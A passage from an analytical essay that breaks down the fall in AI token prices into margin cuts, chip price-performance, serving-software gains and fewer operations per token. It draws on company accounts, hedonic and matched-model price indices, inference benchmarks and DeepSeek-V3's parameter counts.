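Du nevertheless credits technology with the whole fall in cost. In the paper's decomposition, a productivity residual accounts for 103.7% of the fall and chips for −0.9%, which would mean that chips slightly raised costs. The paper gives no table or calculation for these figures. The chip share might be near zero because the paper tracks the price per chip instead of per operation, since newer chips cost more but do far more work.

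A larger problem is that the residual comes from prices. By the price identity, the price of a token changes as follows:

change in log price = change in log operations per token + change in log chip cost per peak operation − change in log utilisation + change in log (1 + markup)

Subtracting the chip term leaves a remainder that combines changes in operations, utilisation and markup. Suppose a host sells tokens at ten times their cost until a rival forces it to sell at cost. The price falls tenfold with no change in the model, software or chips. The chip term is zero, so the calculation attributes the whole fall to "productivity".

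Robert Solow's original method, which Du follows, avoids this by comparing the quantity of output with the quantities of labour and capital used to produce it. The same calculation works with prices only if markups stay constant, and Du's account of May 2024 implies that they did not. If competition took over from technology at that point, the 103.7% must include a cut in margins of unknown size. The two findings are consistent only if competition worked entirely by pushing companies to innovate faster.

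The same difficulty affects Du's estimate that the technological frontier moved outwards 4.1-fold during 2024. Du treats a model's price as the input and its quality score as the output, so a price cut on an unchanged model counts as technical progress. Du also finds that the frontier did not move between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

The MIT comparison with open-weight models was too imprecise to settle how much margins contributed, but company accounts offer a more direct check.

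### What the companies' accounts show

A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is mostly inference. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙), a Chinese report on documents that The Information obtained, gives OpenAI's gross margin as 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier, on revenue of $5.7 billion and direct costs of $3.5 billion. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports a margin of 42% for 2025 as a whole, so the margin rose during 2025 and then slipped.

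OpenAI earned more from its customers than it spent on serving them, at least on average, so its losses do not show that it sells tokens below cost. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that the company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit but spent nearly four times that amount, $8.6 billion, on research and development to build new models.

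Anthropic disclosed its finances in October and November 2026, when it filed to go public. It reports its spending on all compute and infrastructure, including training, so the figures don't show its gross margin. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) puts this spending at 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the same months of 2025 it exceeded revenue, at $4.4 billion against $2.5 billion, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

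The table converts these figures into revenue per dollar of cost, which corresponds to one plus the markup.

| Company and period | Cost counted | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one day in early 2025 | Chip rental, with revenue at R1's list price | $6.45 (theoretical) |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2025 | Direct cost of the service | $1.49 |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | Direct cost of the service | $1.72 |
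| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Direct cost of the service | $1.64 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2025 | All compute, including training | $0.58 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | All compute, including training | $2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute, including training | $1.72 |

These numbers count against the pricing view for 2025 and early 2026. If thinner margins had driven prices down, revenue per dollar of cost should have fallen. At OpenAI, this ratio rose by about 10% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, so the cost of providing the service fell faster than what customers paid for it. At Anthropic, it roughly tripled between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, although much of the increase could come from sales growing faster than spending on training.

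Company-wide figures can obscure changes in token prices. ChatGPT subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and the company's margin would change if subscribers used the service more or less, even if token prices stayed the same. OpenAI could also have cut its margin on small models sold to developers while earning more elsewhere. The accounts make it unlikely that a general fall in margins drove prices down, but they do not rule out deep margin cuts on particular models. They also start too late to cover the price war of 2024.

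Anthropic's margin shrank in the third quarter of 2026 mostly because its costs rose. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without those cuts and discounts, revenue per dollar of compute would have been about $1.78 instead of $1.72, so they account for roughly a sixth of the drop from $2.08.

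The $600 million is also rare evidence of what customers actually paid, including discounts that list prices don't show. It equals 3.4% of what the quarter's revenue would otherwise have been. If Anthropic made cuts of that size every quarter, its customers would pay about 13% less each year for the same usage. That is much less than the fivefold or tenfold yearly declines at the cheap end of the market, although it doesn't account for any improvement in the models.

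### How far margins can fall

A seller with a gross margin of m can cut its price by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − m) before the price reaches cost. OpenAI's 39% margin allows a cut by a factor of 1.64. At the 5.3× yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond, price cuts would use up that margin in three and a half months. DeepSeek's theoretical margin of 85% would last 13 months. For margins alone to explain two years of decline at that rate, sellers would have had to start with a margin of 96%.

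Past that point, a company has to cover the difference with investors' money or profits from other products. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a note for investors, describes a lower price as either better economics or a subsidy. But a seller can also lower the price of an unchanged model by giving up some of its profit while still covering its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have been able to do this in 2026.

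Margin cuts are also reversible, because a company can end a subsidy whenever it likes, whereas a developer who has found a way to reach the same score with fewer operations keeps that knowledge. Zhu found one model that its developer sold at a temporary launch discount, and when such a discount ends, the price rises for purely commercial reasons. Scarce chips can also push prices up, since a seller that can't serve every customer has little reason to compete on price.

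Prices at the top of the market rose in 2026. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, then its flagship, when it launched the model in November 2025. In autumn 2026, its Fable 5.1 model cost $10, according to Sacra, and the newer Opus 5.5 cost $4. A customer who always bought the most expensive model on general sale paid twice as much as before, while one who stayed with the Opus line paid 20% less. The price of Sonnet, the cheaper line, fell from $3 in February 2025 to $2.

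Higher prices for new frontier models are weak evidence of higher margins, because those models may also cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 went on sale in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Du reads this as a sign that frontier prices depend more on what customers will pay than on cost. But by Du's figures, OpenAI used 115 times as much computation to train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek did to train V3. GPT-4.5 was probably a much larger model, with a much higher cost per token.

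Du also finds that flagship prices hardly follow a trend, with a half-life of 3.6 years compared with 1.1 years for the cheapest tier. This is partly a result of how Du defines the tiers. One criterion for a flagship is a price above $5 per million input tokens, so a model that matches last year's flagship for $2 goes into a lower tier. Prices in the flagship tier therefore stay high no matter how quickly the price of a given ability falls.

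### Prices of existing and new models

An unchanged model's price can fall only through cheaper chips, better serving or a lower margin. Tracking the prices of existing models might therefore show how much of the overall decline came from these causes and how much came from better models.

Zhu has the data for such a comparison, with 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered from archived web pages. A matched-model index compares each model's price with its own price the month before and averages the changes. It leaves out a new model until its second month because the model has no earlier price to compare. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs).

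A hedonic index uses regression to compare old and new models at the same quality. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and fitted the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. Zhu refitted the equation over successive 13-month windows, so that β could change over time, and joined the results into an index. The index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%.

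The regression also divides each monthly change into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while the gain in capability was equivalent to a fall of 0.58 a year. The whole decline therefore came from better models selling at roughly the same prices as the models they surpassed.

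Most of the decline came in a few steps, and February and September 2025 account for half of it. DeepSeek-R1 contributed about a third of February's fall, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, contributed nearly two thirds of September's. In both months, models already on sale hardly affected the index.

The index then rose by a total of 0.05 over the seven months from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At the average rate for the full period, it would have fallen by 0.30, which is outside the interval. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be noise from the sample of prices, although the data are still consistent with a slower decline.

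The size of the decline depends heavily on the capability scale. When developers train a model on a benchmark's questions, its score overstates its ability. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which the index uses. With all ten benchmarks, the yearly fall was between 0.51 and 0.89, depending on which of three treatments of measurement error Zhu used. Without the six, it was between 0.34 and 0.38, and two of the three intervals included zero.

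The evidence about competition also depends on which benchmarks make up the capability scale. With all ten benchmarks, and taking the capability estimates at face value, one standard deviation of extra capability multiplied the price by 3.5 in the first window and by only 1.9 in the last, which would suggest that sellers were losing some of their ability to charge extra for better models. Without the six suspect benchmarks, the multiple rose from 1.3 to 1.6.

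### Whether an unchanged model's price follows its cost

Taken at face value, the matched-model index would count against the pricing view. Cheaper chips, better serving and thinner margins would together account for 0.07 of the annual fall of 0.51, or about 14%, and better models would account for the other 86%.

But this works only if sellers adjust the prices of existing models when costs change, and they mostly don't. Chip price-performance improves by 30% to 49% a year, which by itself should cut the cost of serving an unchanged model by 23% to 33%, but the model's price fell by 7%. Some hosts still run chips they bought years ago and gain nothing from cheaper new ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sellers kept much of the saving.

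Other evidence shows that list prices are sticky. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% had the same lowest price in both months. OpenAI has charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus since February 2023, though it has replaced the models behind it several times. Anthropic said in its filing that it introduced price reductions "as part of new model versions", so customers had to wait for a launch to get them. Zhu points to a precedent in computer chips, where list prices of existing processors became sticky and a matched-model index understated how fast prices were falling.

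When prices are sticky, savings from chips and serving build up unseen and then appear all at once in the price of the next model. In this invented example, the seller sets its price at twice its cost at each launch:

| | Old model at launch | Old model two years later | New model of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per million tokens | $5.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
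| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Price ÷ cost | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

On a log scale, the new model's smaller number of operations accounts for 58% of the fall from $10 to $3, and cheaper chips account for the other 42%. But the matched-model index shows no change, and the hedonic index eventually shows the whole fall as the result of a better model's arrival. The markup on the old model also rose for two years before the launch reset it, so a company's average margin may stay steady even while the margin on each model changes a lot.

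The 0.07 a year is therefore better read as the saving that sellers passed on to customers who stayed with the same model, not as the fall in costs. The other 86% of the decline can't all count as algorithmic progress, because the prices of new models reflect lower operation counts, accumulated hardware savings and new decisions about margin, and list prices alone can't separate these.

When a company cuts the price of an existing model, the size of the cut can still help identify the cause. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (a factor of 5) and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20% (a factor of 1.25). Cheaper chips and general improvements in serving should help both models by similar amounts, which leaves a fourfold reduction specific to Luna.

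张 attributes the cuts to competition from open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, and to business customers spending more carefully on AI. By mid-August, Luna had the third-highest token volume on OpenRouter, according to Sacra. This suggests that OpenAI was trying to win customers at the cheap end of the market. But outsiders would have seen much the same thing if OpenAI had improved serving in a way that suited only Luna, or had quietly switched to a smaller model under the same name.

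### Why the whole-market index falls more slowly

Zhu's estimate is a factor of 1.7 a year, while studies of the cheapest adequate model report 5× to 13×. Averaging explains part of the gap. Suppose ten equally capable models all sell for $10, and an equally capable eleventh launches at $1. The cheapest price falls by 90%. A hedonic index that gives every model the same weight falls by only 19%, because ten of the eleven still cost $10, and a matched-model index doesn't change.

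Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. For models above the January 2025 median, the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, slightly slower than the main index. For those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or a factor of 2.3. Both rates are well below those in the other studies, even though those studies also describe a buyer looking for the lowest price.

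The period probably matters, because Zhu's window opens in January 2025, after the price war, whereas the MIT sample starts in April 2024, just before it. An earlier OECD index, which Zhu cites, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 log points a year, although it also covers models for images and other media. The choice of threshold matters as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31× a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7× among the lowest, and Zhu's rates are close to the lower figure. Zhu's index tracks the price per token, while the MIT and newer Epoch AI estimates also include the number of tokens a model uses.

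Weighting by use brings the estimates closer together. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, a simpler version of Zhu's hedonic index fell by a factor of about 7 a year (1.94 in logs) when every model counted equally, and by a factor of about 22 (3.07 in logs) when models counted in proportion to the tokens customers bought. The sample covers one marketplace, whose customers can switch models easily, so the rates may not apply to large companies with long contracts. Over the same year, the average price of each existing model in the sample rose by about 27% (0.24 in logs), so the savings went to customers who moved to newer models.

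## The view that chips and serving systems contribute more than chip prices suggest

After correcting for growth in peak operations per second per dollar, Gundlach and colleagues attributed the remaining fall in cost, about 3× a year, to algorithmic progress. If newer chips and serving software have raised token output faster than peak speed has grown, part of that 3× doesn't come from better models.

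### How fast chips improve per dollar

The hardware figure of 30% a year comes from Rahman's estimate for Epoch AI, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). Epoch AI priced each chip at one eighth of what an eight-chip Nvidia server cost at release, so the series doesn't track what later buyers paid or how many of each chip they bought.

Epoch AI's newer series covers 24 chips from 2023 to 2025, weights each by quarterly spending on it, and uses chip prices that exclude the server. Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its Blackwell generation.

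The MIT data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they cover nearly all of the fast period. Weighted by spending, Epoch AI's quarterly figures for peak speed per dollar rose from 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024 to 2.33 in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.8× a year, where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price. A correction of 1.3× therefore looks too low for a host that bought the same mix of chips as everyone else, even on peak speed alone.

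A host that kept buying H100s gained much less. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, its performance per dollar improved by about 8% a year. The right correction therefore depends on which chips served the models in the MIT sample, which can't be determined from token prices.

### What peak speed leaves out

The choice of which operations to count also changes the result. Chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits, and each generation has added support for shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, reaches 15 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's price series multiplies operations by bits, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. A series from Our World in Data uses 32-bit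 arithmetic, so it misses these gains.

| Basis of comparison | GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.5× |
| Operations weighted by bits, as in Epoch AI's price series | 3.75× |
| Operations at the shortest length each chip supports | 7.5× |
| Output on long agent tasks, by Epoch AI's new index | about 25× |

The jump to 25× in the last row reflects memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures that show how the links help. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 billion bytes at four bits per weight. A rack of 72 linked GB200 chips reads 576 trillion bytes per second, so it can fetch the whole model in 0.9 milliseconds. If a host splits those 72 chips into nine separate servers, each server needs its own copy of the model and reads at a ninth of the speed, so fetching the weights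 takes about 8 milliseconds.

The linked rack also stores one copy of the weights instead of nine, which frees 4 trillion of its 13.4 trillion bytes of memory for users' KV caches. None of this changes total peak FLOP/s, because the number of chips and their peak speed are the same in both cases.

Memory size matters most for AI agents, which work through long sessions and often pause while a tool runs. In Kimi K2.6, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.28 GB, so a 128,000-token session takes about 4.5 GB. When the caches no longer fit in memory, the server has to drop some of them and process the same text again later.

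Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of this problem by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 coding sessions at a time on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, for eight hours per configuration. When the caches had to fit in the chips' own memory, 60% of the prompt-reading work repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA sells such storage, and the workload suits it well. Part of the gain came from avoiding repeated operations rather than from keeping the chips busier.

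More memory helps much less on other workloads. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, as IFP, a US think tank, notes. According to guidance from Amazon's cloud business, reproduced by Nexithon Technologies, the H200 delivers only about 9% more throughput than the H100 and costs about 17% more. For a host whose models already fit comfortably in the H100's memory, the H200 made tokens slightly more expensive.

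### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle and expresses the result as a number of GB300s. On long agent tasks, one GB300 has the capacity of about 25 H100s. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server. Both use the same silicon, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the links between chips.

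In Epoch AI's series, the GB300 has about 2.3 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100 and 3.75 times the peak performance per chip, which implies that it costs about 1.6 times as much. Adjusting for that price difference reduces the 25-fold gain on agent tasks to roughly 15-fold per dollar of chip price. A correction based on peak performance would attribute only a 2.3-fold gain to hardware and count the rest as algorithmic progress.

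Li then combined the index with data on chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agent tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This gain is per unit of computing power, but a price correction needs a gain per dollar. If a dollar also buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much peak computing power each year, the combined gain per dollar is 2.3× to 2.6×. That probably double-counts a little, because the higher figure already includes some of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic.

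Six months earlier, Epoch AI had found almost no gain of this kind. In its May 2026 model, the world's computing power grew 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1×. Epoch estimated that token capacity, for a fixed AI model and text length, would grow at the same rate as computing power.

In the May model, every chip was already in a 72-chip rack, which probably explains much of the difference. The November figures include the move from older chips and smaller servers to these racks. Hosts can make that move only once, so it would be a mistake to expect the 1.8× to repeat every year.

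The choice of workload also favours new chips. Developers now build very large models, and customers use them for long agent sessions, partly because current hardware can handle both. H100s are bad at this work, but in 2024 they mostly served smaller models with shorter contexts. GPQA Diamond questions are short, so the hardware gain on them is probably well below the gain on agent tasks. The index therefore can't simply replace the MIT correction.

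### Comparing chips on the same model

The index models what chips can do, so measurements on real systems are a useful check. The largest public set is InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark runs open-weight models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. It repeats a test whenever the configuration changes, such as after a new software release, and keeps the old results. One of its workloads replays the structure of recorded coding sessions, including pauses and sub-agents, but replaces the users' text with synthetic text.

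Running the same model on two generations of chip isolates most of the effect of hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The newer rack, the GB300, can do 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and costs 1.2 times as much to own and run, so its specifications imply 1.25 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Its memory is no faster, yet in the best case it produced 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar.

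SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to memory size. The GB300 rack holds 20.7 trillion bytes, compared with 13.4 trillion for the older rack, so a host can spread the model over its chips in ways that don't fit on the older one. The gain therefore comes in a jump once a better arrangement fits. It is also the largest gain at any speed, and the average across all speeds would be lower.

Eight-chip servers show a different pattern. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, which covers results up to 22 July 2026, the best B200 result on the same model was 255 output tokens per second per chip, at 75 tokens per second per user. The newer B300 reached 247 at that speed and had higher throughput than the B200 only at 100 tokens per second per user. The two results used different serving software, so better tuning on the B200 may have hidden an advantage of the newer chip. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic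 Inference Costs* reports that the B300 cost 10% more than the B200 on an agent workload using a later version of the model.

The speed that users expect greatly changes these comparisons. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user, when handling 1,536 simultaneous requests. With five requests, the total was about 800, but each user received 161. When each generation of chip also has to meet a speed target, an old chip that can barely reach it compares very poorly with a new one.

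This helps explain the wide range of results in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which compared Blackwell racks with Hopper chips. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, the Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar, depending on the speed of the answers. The comparison used DeepSeek-R1, whose many experts suit a large rack of linked chips. Even the low end is far above what the chips' peak speeds would suggest, but most customers of cheap models don't need fast answers from a model of that size.

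### Comparing software on the same chip

Serving software can raise output without changing the chip or the model. In chunked prefill, for example, the server starts reading the next batch of prompts while still writing answers for the current one, which keeps both the arithmetic units and the memory busy.

Epoch AI's timings for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 show how much time overlapping reading and writing can save. With 869 users, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, reading the prompts takes about 0.87 seconds and writing the answers about 1.3 seconds. Perfect overlap would cut the total from 2.17 seconds to 1.3, so the rack would produce 1.7 times as many tokens in the same time. The number of operations per token doesn't change, so the whole gain appears in the price identity as higher utilisation.

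Real systems fall well short of these ideal timings. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 InferenceX runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and estimated that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, although the memory figure also reflects time spent sending data between chips. Software still has a lot of room to improve.

The most clearly dated evidence of how quickly software improves comes from training. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the same GPT-3-sized model on H100s during 2024. Utilisation rose from 34% in January to 54% in December with 16-bit numbers, and from 29.5% to 39.5% with 8-bit numbers. Software alone therefore produced gains of about 1.6× and 1.3× in under a year. These rates may not carry over to inference, because training processes huge batches and is slowed by memory access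 much less often than generating answers is.

The cloud company Lambda reported a much smaller gain for inference, with software alone raising throughput by 9% when it ran Llama 3.1 8B on B200 chips for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. A small, conventional model leaves less to tune than a huge mixture-of-experts model spread over a rack. Software for a new chip also tends to start out poor and improve quickly, so the rate depends on when the measurement begins. A yearly gain between 1.1× and 1.6× would fit these results, but they are too few and too different to support a single estimate.

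### When a gain needs both the chip and the model

Hardware and model design also affect each other, which makes their separate shares harder to define. A mixture of experts with hundreds of small experts may run badly on eight chips and very well on 72. In this invented example, the prices are for a million tokens at equal quality:

| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10 | $5 |
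| New model | $6 | $1 |

The price falls tenfold, from $10 to $1. If the new chips arrive first, they halve the price and the new model then cuts it fivefold. If the new model arrives first, the price falls only to $6 and the chips then cut it sixfold. Measured in logarithms, the chips account for 30% of the fall in the first case and 78% in the second. Logarithms remove the effect of order only when each cause has the same proportional effect whatever else has changed, which is not the case here.

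This joint gain in effect counts as algorithmic progress under the MIT method, which subtracts only the improvement in peak speed. It counts as hardware progress when today's models are compared on old and new chips. Neither choice is wrong, so people who agree on every price can still disagree widely about hardware's share.

### What pushed costs up

Each recent Nvidia generation has cost more per hour than the one before. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning and running a GB200 at $2.21 per hour and a GB300 at $2.65. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* found that a GB200 in a 72-chip rack cost nearly twice as much per hour as competing platforms. These higher rates don't raise the cost per token if output rises faster than the hourly cost, as it did for large models in the tests above.

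Costs can also rise more directly, if the same chip becomes more expensive to rent. Erdil's cost model for 2024 used a rate of $2 per hour for an H100, and DeepSeek used the same rate for its H800s in early 2025. Both are round numbers chosen for a calculation, so they are weak evidence that rents were stable. But they show no sign of the steep fall in rents needed to explain much of the drop in token prices over that period.

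In 2026, scarcity put upward pressure on prices. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4×. Its measures of demand were rough, and one of them, the number of tokens Google processed, includes tokens from small, cheap models. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. Anthropic's heavy spending on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter is consistent with such a shortage.

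Memory is one of the bottlenecks. IFP notes that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a shortage affects both. The newest chips are the most exposed, because a GB300 rack has 54% more memory than a GB200 rack. If memory made up a fifth of a server's cost and memory prices doubled, the server would cost 20% more, which would cancel about two thirds of a year's progress at 30% a year.

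### Choosing a hardware deflator

To remove the effect of hardware from token prices, we need a measure of hardware costs, which economists call a deflator. The obvious candidates are the chip's purchase price, the full cost of ownership and the rental price.

Purchase prices are the easiest to collect, but they leave out servers, networking, electricity and buildings, which add more to the cost of recent chips than to that of older ones. From the H100 to the GB200, peak performance per dollar rises about 1.8-fold by purchase price. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the GB200 needed to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to break even on ownership cost, which makes the gain about 1.6-fold by ownership cost. From the GB200 to the GB300, the gain is 1.3-fold by purchase price and 1.25-fold by ownership cost.

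Purchase prices also include the chip designer's profit. For chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI records what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, partly because its recorded cost excludes a designer's margin like Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip was only 4% faster but delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar, at a total cost of $1.05 per chip-hour. A host that rents the chip from Amazon would also pay Amazon's margin, which would reduce that advantage.

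Rental prices are closest to what the hosts in the MIT sample pay, since most of them rent. Rental prices also respond quickly to scarcity, which purchase prices and ownership costs mostly don't reflect. If the rent on an H100 rose from $2.00 to $2.50 in a year while the price of a given result fell 4.6-fold, factors other than rent must together have cut that price 5.75-fold. Applying the standard 1.3× correction to the same fall would attribute only a 3.5-fold cut to those factors.

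Rental prices are the right deflator for explaining a host's costs, but they reflect cloud companies' margins as well as technology. Ownership cost is better for measuring technical progress in chips because it changes less when demand changes. Either cost has to be measured per token produced on a suitable workload, because measuring it per peak operation leaves out much of the gain.

### How the residual changes

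The table applies three illustrative hardware factors to the MIT price trends for open-weight models, whose prices fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× a year on Mock AIME. The 90% intervals in brackets account for error in the price trend but treat the hardware factor as exact.

| Hardware factor per year | Possible basis | Residual, GPQA Diamond | Residual, Mock AIME | Hardware share, GPQA Diamond | Algorithmic share, GPQA Diamond |
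|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Leading chips at launch, peak speed | 3.5× (1.7 to 7.4) | 3.6× (1.5 to 8.7) | 16% | 76% |
| 1.8× | Chips sold during the MIT period, peak speed | 2.6× (1.2 to 5.3) | 2.6× (1.1 to 6.3) | 35% | 56% |
| 2.5× | Peak speed plus gains from memory and links | 1.8× (0.9 to 3.8) | 1.9× (0.8 to 4.5) | 55% | 37% |

With a hardware factor of 2.5×, hardware overtakes algorithms as the largest cause of the fall on GPQA Diamond, and both intervals are consistent with no algorithmic progress. In every row, the residual still includes gains from serving software. If software added 1.3× a year on top of a hardware factor of 1.8×, better models would account for only about 2×.

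The highest factor is hard to justify for the MIT sample. It would apply only if the hosts of cheap models moved quickly to 72-chip racks and those models gained as much from the racks as long agent tasks do. A factor of 1.8× requires only that hosts kept up with the market's general shift to Blackwell. If hosts stayed with H100s, the factor would be about 1.1× and the residual would be above 4×.

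The earlier MIT post priced old and new models on about the same date, so it provides a check that needs no deflator. Its lower estimate is about 3× a year for output tokens, which is closer to the residuals in the first two rows than to the 1.8× in the third, but this estimate doesn't account for longer answers. For cheap models on short questions, a hardware factor between 1.3× and 1.8× fits best. For the largest models on long agent tasks, 2.5× or more is plausible while hosts are still moving to large racks.

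## Which efficiency gains reduce the number of operations

After correcting for hardware, prices still fall by roughly 1.8× to 3.6× a year. This may be mostly because newer models need fewer operations to reach the same score. But prices could have fallen just as fast with little change in the number of operations if hosts learned to keep their chips busier or make each operation cheaper. Both the algorithmic and the serving explanations fit the same prices, so prices alone can't show how much the number of operations fell.

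The MIT work does not establish which efficiency gains reduce the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress in inference as reducing the operations needed for a given task, but they estimate it from prices. In their earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can include innovations that "do not strictly save FLOPS", such as quantisation and better scheduling.

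The post sorts techniques into those that lower the number of active parameters needed for a given quality and those that lower the cost per parameter. That is close to a division by operations, but not the same. For example, the post puts KV caching in the second group. Without a cache, a model would have to process the whole text again for every new token, so caching saves a huge number of operations without changing any parameter. (Hosts already used it before 2024, so it can't explain much of the recent fall in prices.)

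### Smaller models and distillation

The simplest way to cut operations is to train a smaller model on more and better text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The developer pays for the extra training once, and every token the model processes afterwards takes fewer operations.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which matched or beat Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral's release. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the number of operations per token fell from about 14 billion to 4.8 billion.

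Distillation also produces a small model. The developer runs a large model on many prompts and trains the small one to reproduce its answers, or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the single correct token in ordinary training text. The small model then runs alone, so its size determines the number of operations.

Distilling a large model into a smaller one, or pruning it (removing the less useful weights), reduces the number of operations per token but may not reduce the number needed to reach a given score. Xiao and colleagues looked at five small models made in these ways, and only Gemma 2 9B performed better for its size than the model it came from. The other four had lost more ability than their smaller size would justify, perhaps because the developers had not trained them for long enough. All five models date from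 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### Mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3

A mixture of experts reduces the number of operations without making the model smaller. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts. In each of those 58 layers, a router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert is always active (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters in total.

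*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the model down layer by layer, which makes it possible to rebuild the active count:

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | All parameters | Multiplied for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Attention in 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Ordinary feedforward parts of the first 3 layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
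| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Table that turns tokens into numbers | 0.9 billion | none (a lookup) |
| Table that turns numbers back into tokens | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| **Total** | **671 billion** | **about 37 billion** |

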